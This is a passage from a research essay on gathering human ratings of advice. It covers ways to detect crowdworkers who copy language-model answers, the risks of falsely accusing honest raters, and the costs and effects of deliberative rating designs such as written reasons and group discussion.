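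Model-assisted ratings are easier to detect when the ratings are more detailed. For reviews of conference papers, detection F1 fell from 97.2 to 72.3 per cent when Li and colleagues kept only one of the five scores that each reviewer gave. For the chatbot replies, it fell from 72.9 to 57.7 per cent when they merged strong and weak preferences. A wisdom rating that is a single forced choice is therefore about the hardest kind to check. Scores on all five Berlin criteria would be much easier to check, but the Berlin procedure gives each rater one criterion to prevent a halo effect, so a requester would have to weigh better detection against less independent scores.

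The method also assumes that a whole batch comes from one source, but the ChatGPT histories suggest that many people ask about only part of a study. Detection worsened when the judgments came from a mixture of models, with F1 on one dataset falling from 99.8 to 66.9 per cent. The models whose answers people liked best were also the hardest to tell from human judges. Li and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so today's models are probably even harder to detect.

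### Rewarding agreement that a model cannot explain

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, take a different approach, which works on bare labels and needs no training data. Their conditioned correlated agreement mechanism adds one step to basic correlated agreement: the requester first has a language model label the items, then compares only items to which the model gave the same label. A rater's payment for an item is

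(1 if the two raters match on it) − (1 if they match on two different items with the same model label).

Suppose that, on pairs for which the model preferred reply A, honest raters agree 70 per cent of the time on the same pair and 50 per cent of the time across different pairs. Their average score is then 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A rater who copies the model always chooses A. If an honest peer chooses A for half of these pairs, the two match half the time, whether the requester compares their answers to the same pair or to different ones, so the copier averages 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. Two copiers always match in both comparisons, so they also average 0.

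In practice a copier's score is close to zero but not exactly zero, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. When it does, the requester's labels don't account for everything that copiers have in common.

Zhang and colleagues tested the mechanism on existing data. One dataset contained 10,461 comparisons between chatbot replies, labelled by people on Prolific, and another contained social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. They replaced some of the labellers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied a language model on every item, some answered at random, and others nearly always gave the most common label.

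The researchers judged each scoring method by the area under its ROC curve. For every possible cut-off score, the curve plots the share of cheats caught against the share of honest raters wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Data | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on GPT-4's labels |
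|---|---|---|
| Preferences between replies | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Hatefulness | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The clear improvement was on preferences, the data most like a comparison of advice, and it was even larger in the worst cases. In the worst tenth of preference trials, the ordinary mechanism scored 0.43 or less, so it ranked cheats above honest raters more often than not. The conditioned version scored 0.77 or less in its worst tenth. Older methods did about as well or better when few cheats copied a model or when each copied a different one.

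These results depend on the requester having labels from a model similar to the one raters copy from. When the labels came from a different model, copiers often kept much of their advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a requester who doesn't know which model people use can calculate the score with several models and take the lowest. However, this also gives an honest rater more chances to score badly. The five models in the tests were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open ones, all much less capable than those raters use now.

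The guarantee that honesty pays best covers only simple copying, in which a rater reports their own judgment on some items and a model's answer or a guess on the rest. It doesn't cover a rater who forms an opinion and then combines it with the model's. A stronger guarantee would cover this too, but only if the requester's labels accounted for nearly everything that copied answers share with each other and with the truth, and the researchers found that real data did not meet this condition. This is a serious limitation for wisdom ratings, because it leaves out conscientious raters who ask a model for a second opinion and move towards it.

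### How much is left for careful raters

The mechanism pays raters only for what they know beyond the model, which may not be much. The table shows the average payment per rater for the careful raters, hurried raters and copiers from the section on payment schemes, assuming that the whole panel behaves the same way and that errors are otherwise independent. As in that section, the copied model picks the wiser reply 90 per cent of the time.

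| Everyone on the panel | Unconditioned | Same model label | Same reply longer | Both the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.042 |
| Picks the longer reply | 0.320 | 0.287 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the model | 0.500 | 0 | 0.449 | 0 |

Comparing only items with the same model label removes the reward for copying the model, but it also cuts the reward for care by nearly two thirds, because careful raters mostly agree on pairs that the model also gets right. It barely changes the reward for choosing by length. However, the mechanism works with any easily obtained answer that the requester can also observe, including which reply is longer. Comparing only items that match on both the model's label and which reply is longer rewards only careful judgment. Zhang and colleagues did not test length this way, and a requester can't do the same for a surface cue it hasn't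 noticed.

A reward of 0.042 is small compared with the random variation in each payment. A careful rater would need to judge over 1,000 items, rather than about 125, before their advantage over random clicking reached twice its standard error. Few people will judge that many dilemmas, so the mechanism is better suited to assessing a panel, or to choosing whose work to check, than to setting one person's pay.

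An honest rater can also lose money if she makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a retired counsellor chooses the wiser reply 90 per cent of the time, and her mistakes happen to match the model's. Her answers are identical to a copier's, so she earns nothing, while the less accurate raters around her earn 0.045 per item. A rater can still earn money while often agreeing with the model if her mistakes are independent of the model's. If she is right 95 per cent of the time, she would agree with it on 86 per cent of pairs and earn about 0.08 per item with careful peers.

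If a project aims to find what the model misses, a requester can fairly decide not to rehire the counsellor when her ratings add nothing to what the model provides for a few cents. That is a poor reason to withhold her pay, since she did the work, and no reason to call her a cheat. If the project aims to learn what thoughtful people prefer, her opinion counts as much as anyone's, even when the model gives the same answer.

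### Wrongly accused raters

In the simulations, honest workers scored higher on average than every type of cheat, but some scored below the average cheat. Zhang and colleagues think some of those workers may have been cheating in the original data, and others may have had especially difficult items. A requester could not tell from the scores which explanation applied to a given worker.

A detector with an area under the curve of 0.85 can still flag more honest raters than copiers when copiers are rare. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches half the copiers also flags about 7 per cent of the honest raters. On a panel of 1,000 with 50 copiers, it would flag 25 copiers and 68 honest raters, so nearly three quarters of the accusations would be false.

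A failed test can therefore be stronger evidence of an AI agent on one platform than on another. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 2.4 per cent of people failed its tests for AI agents in person, compared with between 6 and 41 per cent of respondents on seven online platforms. If honest people fail as often online as in person and the tests catch every agent, honest people would account for about 39 per cent of failures on the platform with the lowest failure rate and less than 4 per cent on the platform with the highest.

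Honest people may well fail tests more often online, where they have distractions and unfamiliar behaviour may be misread. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment platform CloudResearch, investigated Mechanical Turk accounts that seemed to belong to bots. When shown pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96 per cent of these respondents gave the Indian-English name, and video interviews confirmed that people were behind such accounts. Many had poor English and wanted the money, so their answers were still bad data, but it would have been wrong to accuse them of being bots. Justin Sulik, a psychologist also quoted in the article, adds that even people who are trying hard have lapses of attention.

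Experts disagree about how much better detection tools can help. Litman says that his company can identify AI agents with "pretty much 100% accuracy" from their behavior on a page, while Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that detection works only in narrow situations. Both have a stake in the answer, since Litman has a product to sell and Westwood has a warning to defend. Their claims are also about agents that complete whole surveys, so they don't cover a person who asks a chatbot about one dilemma.

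An accused worker can lose more than the fee. Xu and Malkin admitted only people with an approval rate above 98 per cent, so someone with 100 completed tasks would lose access to studies like theirs if two of those tasks were rejected. A worker who faces a 2.4 per cent risk of a false accusation in each of 50 studies has a 70 per cent chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. Raters also struggle to defend themselves because they can't prove that an opinion was their own. OpenAI's contractors, whose reviewers have orders not to trust AI detectors, may not even learn what made a reviewer suspicious.

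Requesters can reduce this harm by deciding separately whether to exclude a rating and whether to pay for it. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, regardless of suspicion. Dropping a doubtful rating then costs the requester one fee, and honest workers lose no pay, but neither do cheats. A requester could pay everyone the basic fee but reserve bonuses and invitations to later projects for raters whose work shows no strong signs of copying. The requester could also let workers respond to a suspicion before it goes on their record.

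Excluding ratings can still bias the results, even if every rater is paid. Suppose honest raters are evenly divided between a model's advice and a columnist's, and a detector wrongly removes a tenth of those who prefer the model's advice because their taste resembles a model's. The model's share falls from 50 to 47 per cent, whereas copied ratings would have raised it. Requesters should therefore report the result with and without the suspected ratings. If the winner changes, the comparison is inconclusive.

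Celebi and colleagues suggest recruiting widely for a short baseline study, then inviting back only the people who gave high-quality answers. For wisdom ratings, the baseline could include questions with known answers and a few dilemmas that raters discuss on a video call, explaining their choices. The requester would then have a reason to trust a rater without having to interpret clicks. However, the call would favour people who are articulate on camera, and someone who judged carefully on it may still paste later dilemmas into a chatbot at home.

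## Rating designs that make people deliberate

Besides vetting raters in advance, a requester can require careful thought during the rating itself. In a deliberative rating, the rater must reflect, write down reasons or discuss the question before giving a score. The simplest procedure makes raters wait a few minutes before they can enter a score, while the most elaborate brings several raters together and takes about ten times as long as a quick rating. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with correct answers, where researchers can count the errors that deliberation removed.

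### Time alone with the dilemma

With an enforced reading period, the page shows the dilemma first and then the replies, and accepts a score only after raters have had time to read everything. As with a minimum time under hourly pay, raters can still spend the wait doing something else. None of the experiments described here tested whether such a wait affects ratings of advice. The nearest evidence comes from people who answered difficult questions about life rather than rating other people's answers.

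Staudinger and Baltes (1996), in *Interactive Minds*, recruited 122 pairs of people aged 20 to 70 who already knew each other, and randomly assigned each pair to one of five kinds of preparation. Each person then thought aloud about problems such as what to do when a good friend calls to say they have decided to commit suicide. Expert raters scored the transcripts on the five Berlin criteria.

| Preparation before answering | Scores compared with answering at once |
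|---|---|
| None | – |
| Ten minutes thinking alone | Little or no gain |
| Ten minutes talking with the partner | No gain |
| Ten minutes talking, then five minutes thinking alone | One standard deviation higher |
| Ten minutes imagining what people whose advice they value would say | One standard deviation higher |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of one standard deviation lifts an average answer above about 84 per cent of those people gave without preparation. In a later article with the same main title, *Interactive Minds*, Staudinger and Joos (2000) suggest that people need time after a conversation to absorb what they heard. The extra five minutes can't fully explain the gain, since the imagined conversation worked as well in ten minutes, so how people used the time seems to have mattered more than how much they had.

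Judging advice is a different task, but raters who have already worked out what a good adviser would raise should find it easier to notice what a reply leaves out. A requester could therefore use the wait to ask raters what two people they trust would say to the widow Joyce, before showing them the replies. The question should be about trusted people rather than the rest of the panel, because in the study by Schoenegger and Verheyen, predicting the panel's answers may have shifted people's own.

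### Written reasons and second looks

Another procedure is to have raters give reasons before they score. They might write down one thing that each reply gets right and one that it overlooks, and only then see the scale. Raters who choose a score first may simply write a defence of it.

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of requiring written reasons from workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a named person had lived in a named place. The task is tricky because the official guidelines count a national politician as living in the country, but not someone who only works there. The researchers also chose especially difficult sentences. Workers who only gave answers were right 59 per cent of the time. Those who had to explain each answer and then read an argument against it were right 66 per cent of the time, even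 before they reconsidered.

These workers explained their answers after giving them, so the gain may have come from knowing they would have to explain them. They may also have learned from the arguments they read on earlier sentences. Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out a third explanation, that the longer job retained a different sort of worker.

In a more recent project, *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise and had to record their reasoning by writing out each premise and the conclusion in separate boxes. Agreement among three annotators (Krippendorff's α) rose from 0.018 in the first set of texts to 0.454 in the third. However, the researchers were revising the guidelines at the same time, and the sharpest rise followed a new rule about which content counted as controversial. Some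 errors clustered towards the end of a set, which suggested fatigue or overload, so raters who have to write reasons probably need shorter batches.

Written reasons give a text detector something to examine, but they also tempt raters to use a language model. *Cicero*, a 2019 paper by Chen, Bragg and colleagues, describes a form that disabled copying and pasting and set a minimum length for written answers. Now that ChatGPT exists, a minimum length may increase the temptation, since it adds work that a chatbot can do in seconds. Asking raters for the sentence in the dilemma that most affected their choice would take less writing, and the requester could check whether that sentence is relevant to the score.

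Some designs have raters score an item, move on, and score it again later, instead of asking them for reasons. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators in India revised their own answers or a colleague's on three tasks, and agreement rose on all of them. On the task with the clearest answers, α rose from 0.685 to 0.731. The paper also reports that revision improved people's answers.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) found no such benefit in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. They used the same kind of task as Drapeau and colleagues. The 24 workers who only reconsidered their answers did not detectably improve, and neither did another 26 who also saw how others in their group had answered. With so few workers, the study could have missed a modest gain. Bago and De Neys's experiments are another reason to expect little improvement when people reconsider moral questions.

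A second rating is hardest to interpret if the rater has seen a recommended answer since giving the first. While training annotators for *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of group discussions about chess puzzles, researchers let 12 candidates compare their labels with a reference and revise them. Average agreement with the reference rose from 65 to 92 per cent. According to the paper, the higher figure measures how people responded to the reference and is not evidence of independent agreement. The same applies to wisdom raters who reconsider their scores after seeing an expert's.

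Asking raters to rescore some items after several days shows how stable their judgments are and reduces the influence of memory. The two annotators in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) scored how subjective texts were and later rescored 250 of them. Their second scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. Deliberation could explain this, but the 250 texts also included many on which the two had initially been far apart. The first scores of such texts are likely to contain unusually large errors, so the second scores would have moved closer together even without deliberation.

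Repeat ratings from the same person are less useful for improving an average. In the first section's model of a score, wisdom, the shared surface cue and noise each have a variance of 1. Suppose half of the noise comes from the rater's mood or attention on the day. Averaging one person's scores from two days raises the correlation with wisdom from 0.58 to 0.60, while averaging two people's scores raises it to 0.63. A requester who can afford one more rating should therefore usually get it from a new person.

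### Argument between raters who disagree

Adding more raters does not correct every error. In the earlier example of a marriage with signs of coercion, the counsellor who notices the signs is outvoted on a panel of any size if the raters work alone. If they can argue about their ratings, she can point to the sentence that the others overlooked.

MicroTalk makes workers deliberate without requiring them to be online together. The first worker on a question answers it and writes a justification. Later workers answer the same question, and if their answer conflicts with a stored justification, they must read it and then keep or change their answer. The first worker to disagree also writes a justification, so that each side has one. Workers received five cents for each step, and small bonuses for good arguments and for a correct final answer.

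In the experiment on individual workers, accuracy reached 71 per cent after workers reconsidered their answers. Drapeau and colleagues then used those workers' answers to simulate panels with equal budgets. The full procedure got 84 per cent of the questions right, compared with 58 per cent for simple majority votes and 64 per cent for a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers. Without argument, panels settled on an answer after three or four workers, and adding more didn't help because most people made the same mistake. The median worker took 25 minutes for 20 sentences with MicroTalk and 15 minutes without it.

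Bad arguments also changed people's minds. In an early version, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer as corrected a wrong one. Drapeau and colleagues responded by selecting workers whose justifications scored high on a formula for reading difficulty. This group's accuracy rose from 63 to 78 per cent after they read opposing arguments. The 84 per cent figure also depends on this selection. Choosing wisdom raters this way would be risky, because complex prose is a superficial cue that a language model can produce. Even before such models were common, Chen and colleagues found that the same filter did not improve the quality of their workers.

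The researchers also compared workers' arguments with their own, which were better written. Workers changed their answer 20 per cent of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46 per cent of the time after reading one by the researchers. But the changes that followed the researchers' arguments were no more likely to be towards the correct answer.

A rater who brings a language model's argument into a discussion could therefore do more harm than one who silently copies its score. Suppose ten of eleven raters judge carefully and each pick the wiser reply 75 per cent of the time, while the eleventh copies a model that has picked the worse one. If the copier keeps quiet, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time. If everyone instead reads the model's argument and it persuades 46 per cent of those who disagree, as the researchers' arguments did, the majority is right only 17 per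 cent of the time. That is about the same as if five of the eleven had silently copied the model. This assumes that nobody answers the argument, which is a reason to let raters respond to it.

Chen and colleagues built Cicero to let workers reply to each other. Workers first practise telling a good justification from a poor one, then answer alone. The software then pairs people with different answers in a live text chat, where they can question each other and cite the rules by short names. Two people never discuss the same question twice, but each person may meet several partners, so a worker convinced by a minority argument can pass it on.

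Cicero raised average individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on questions about where people had lived, while a version of MicroTalk's single written argument raised it by 6.8. The difference was statistically significant, though only 12 people took part in the MicroTalk condition. Workers spent an average of 225 seconds on each discussion, compared with 14 seconds reconsidering after a written argument.

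A second test used a word game in which players chose the best of seven to ten words. Twelve people raised their accuracy from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent through discussion. The test had no comparison group, each question had one best answer that experts had checked, and players earned more if they chose it in the end. The result is encouraging for questions with many possible answers, but it provides little evidence about questions with no agreed answer.

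After discussing where people had lived, workers answered further questions alone. They got 73.9 per cent right, compared with 66.7 per cent for people who had not had these discussions, but the difference was not statistically significant. A requester therefore can't assume that a few discussions at the start of a project will improve the ratings people later make alone.

### Disagreements that discussion can settle

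Arguments about where someone lived can end when one worker quotes a rule. Schaekermann and colleagues also wanted to study disagreements that no rule could settle, so they added a task in which workers judged whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. They recruited 316 people on Mechanical Turk for four sessions, each starting an hour after the previous one. Workers first labelled ten texts alone. They were then put in groups of three, where one person disagreed with the other two, and discussed the text over two sessions. Each member then privately submitted a final answer or marked the case "irresolvable", and saw the others' decisions in the last session.

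Discussion improved accuracy on the questions with known answers. Across both tasks, the researchers' statistical model implies that the odds of settling a disagreement were about a ninth as high when everyone in the group attributed it to personal taste as when nobody did. The odds were less than a quarter as high when everyone attributed it to either a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have blamed taste because they had failed to agree.

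Raters may disagree about advice because one of them missed a fact or because they hold different values. If one rater missed that Joyce has just opened a business, another can point it out. But two raters who have read everything may still differ over whether loyalty should come before honesty. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a similar distinction in the research on annotation, between disagreement that comes from carelessness, ambiguity or missing information and disagreement that is subjective. A group can usefully try to reach consensus on whether a reply overlooked a fact. Requiring the group to agree on how much loyalty matters would make the scores more uniform but hide a real difference between people from the requester.

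Discussion can also produce agreement through social pressure. Schaekermann and colleagues tested for this in groups where two members had initially agreed against one. These groups adopted the original majority's answer about half the time, and the researchers conclude that their procedure discourages groupthink. The test is weak, because the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, and we can't tell from the figures whether lone members who gave way were persuaded by a good argument or wanted to fit in. The payment may also have encouraged conformity, since workers could earn a 50-cent bonus on a case only if the whole group submitted the correct answer.

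Another common worry is that fluent or forceful people will dominate. In this experiment, to the researchers' surprise, groups in which some members wrote much more than others were more likely to settle their disagreement, and more likely to settle it correctly. Perhaps the person who knew the rule did most of the explaining, or long, balanced exchanges occurred mainly on hard cases. Neither explanation would reassure someone collecting ratings of advice, because the most talkative rater may only be the most confident.

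Discussion can improve every member's judgment and still make a panel less accurate. If five independent raters each pick the wiser reply 75 per cent of the time, their majority is correct 90 per cent of the time. Suppose that discussion raises each rater's accuracy to 85 per cent but that all five always end with the same answer. The panel is then right only 85 per cent of the time, even though individual accuracy and agreement have both risen, because the five scores amount to a single opinion. The trade-off was different for the hard sentences in MicroTalk, where most people made the same error and a majority vote couldn't correct it.

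Requesters can keep some of the benefits of both independent rating and discussion by recording each rater's private score before the discussion and another afterwards. The first scores preserve the raters' independent opinions, and the changes show how the discussion affected them. Having several separate groups rate the same item also helps, because one group's unanimous view may have come from one persuasive member. If three groups find the same flaw in a reply, the flaw is probably there.

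A moderator could ask quiet members for their views, request evidence for a claim, and stop the group from treating a difference in values as a mistake. The Delphi method, developed for expert forecasts, goes further by keeping the members apart. They submit estimates and reasons in writing, and a facilitator filters and summarises these before asking for a new estimate. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes an annotation project in which researchers sat in on discussions of disputed labels and asked clarifying questions, which helped them revise the labels. The study did not compare these groups with unmoderated ones. A moderator can steer a group unintentionally, for example by asking only one side for evidence.

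### How the procedure shapes the preference

Instructions, training and forms give people time, but they also suggest what to value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with choices between paths in a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. A person comparing two partial routes could prefer the one with more points so far or the one that reflects better decisions.

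People followed one of these standards closely when they were trained in it or shown the relevant totals. Changing only the wording of the question also had a significant effect, though not for every standard in every setting. Training did not always carry over to a new game, where people failed to follow one of the standards, perhaps because it was too tiring to apply.

Requesters can similarly choose which standard raters apply to advice. They can ask which reply is more likely to turn out well, which calls for a forecast, or which adviser reasoned better, which is about the adviser's judgment. The answers can differ because a wise adviser can be unlucky. The form on which raters write their reasons can also affect their ratings. A box for what each reply overlooks may favour longer replies, which usually cover more ground, and a box for unnecessary material may favour shorter ones. The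 requester should try several wordings on the same items before treating the result as the raters' considered view.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their methods as changing how people express preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could make that distinction in the game because they had set the points. Advice about a marriage has no set points, so a requester cannot tell whether training has helped raters express their own view of wisdom or replaced it with the requester's. The Berlin procedure openly replaces it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their answers will train an AI system, so telling raters what the scores are for may change the scores.

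### What deliberation costs

Suppose a requester wants five raters to judge each of 1,000 items and pays them $20 an hour. The longest procedure below gives raters five minutes to read, four to write their reasons, eight to discuss and five to think alone afterwards.

| Procedure | Minutes per rating | Cost of 5,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Quick score | 2 | $3,300 |
| Full reading and score | 5 | $8,300 |
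| Full reading, written reasons and score | 9 | $15,000 |
| Reading, reasons, discussion and time alone | 22 | $36,700 |

These figures leave out platform fees, moderators and time spent waiting for a partner. At 22 minutes a rating, the budget for 1,000 quickly rated items would cover only about 90. That may be enough to compare two advisers, since the Wharton pilot used 20 dilemmas, but training a reward model takes many more. Chen and colleagues accept that someone labelling ordinary training data may do better to buy more labels, even noisy ones. They would reserve argument for the hardest items or for important decisions that need an explanation. But if raters share a preference for longer replies, more quick ratings would not correct it.

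Sending only disputed items to discussion may save the requester little money. If five independent raters are each right 75 per cent of the time, at least one will dissent on 76 per cent of items. Five hurried raters who each choose the longer reply 90 per cent of the time would disagree on only 41 per cent. The rule therefore sends fewer items to discussion when raters share a shortcut, which is when discussion is most needed.

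A requester who checks a sample of quick ratings should therefore include items on which everyone agreed. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a dataset of Arabic posts about anxiety, two annotators had agreed that 189 posts belonged in a leftover category. When two of the researchers reviewed all 1,000 posts against the written guidelines, they moved 96 of those 189 elsewhere. One reviewer proposed each label and the other checked it, and the paper warns that the proposals could have anchored the final decisions, so the reviewers may have made errors of their own. To avoid similar anchoring, a slow panel judging advice should not see the quick scores until it has finished.

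Such a panel could spend 22 minutes per rater on each of 100 randomly chosen items. With five raters, this adds about $3,700 to the $3,300 for quick ratings of the whole set. Suppose the quick ratings favour a model's advice on 57 per cent of items, and the slow panel reverses 20 of the 100 verdicts it checks, 15 against the model and 5 in its favour. That is a net change of 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 47 per cent, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The 100 slow verdicts alone would have given a margin of about 9 points, so the quick ratings added almost no precision.

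If the slow panel reverses only five verdicts, four against the model and one in its favour, the corrected estimate is 54 per cent and the margin shrinks to about 4 points. Getting the same margin from slow ratings alone would require rating about 360 items, at a cost of $13,000 instead of $7,000. Checking a sample therefore saves money when quick and slow judgments mostly agree. When they often differ, the check at least shows that the requester should stop buying quick ratings. The slow panel's verdicts could also determine the first raters' bonuses, as in the payment scheme that uses a later panel.

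### Who can join a live session

Live sessions make it harder to rely on a language model. Raters need to know the dilemma to explain their choice and answer unexpected questions about it, and a moderator on a video call may notice a rater who keeps reading from another window. A text chat offers much less protection, because a participant can paste a partner's question into a chatbot and send back its answer.

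Schaekermann and colleagues deliberately chose text, citing research that written communication avoids bias from tone of voice and from a lack of anonymity. Voice and video make it harder for workers to get hidden help, such as from a chatbot, but may favour people with a confident manner or a familiar accent. Requesters therefore have to weigh that possible bias against the risk of undetected chatbot use in text.

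Scheduling excludes people too. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, workers got an email five minutes before each session and had three minutes to join once it began. About 78 per cent completed all four sessions, for roughly $6 an hour, and the researchers discarded 110 of 418 groups because too few members, or the wrong ones, remained. Cicero's workers sat in an online waiting room until a partner was free. This will be hard for people who care for children, work shifts, live in distant time zones or have an unreliable connection, many of whom know a good deal about the problems in the dilemmas.

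Written exchanges spread over several days would let more of these people take part, but with a greater risk that they would get help from language models. To measure how much model use changed the scores, a requester would have to recruit people who could join either a live panel or a slower written one, then assign them at random. Otherwise the two panels would contain different kinds of people, which could also affect the scores.
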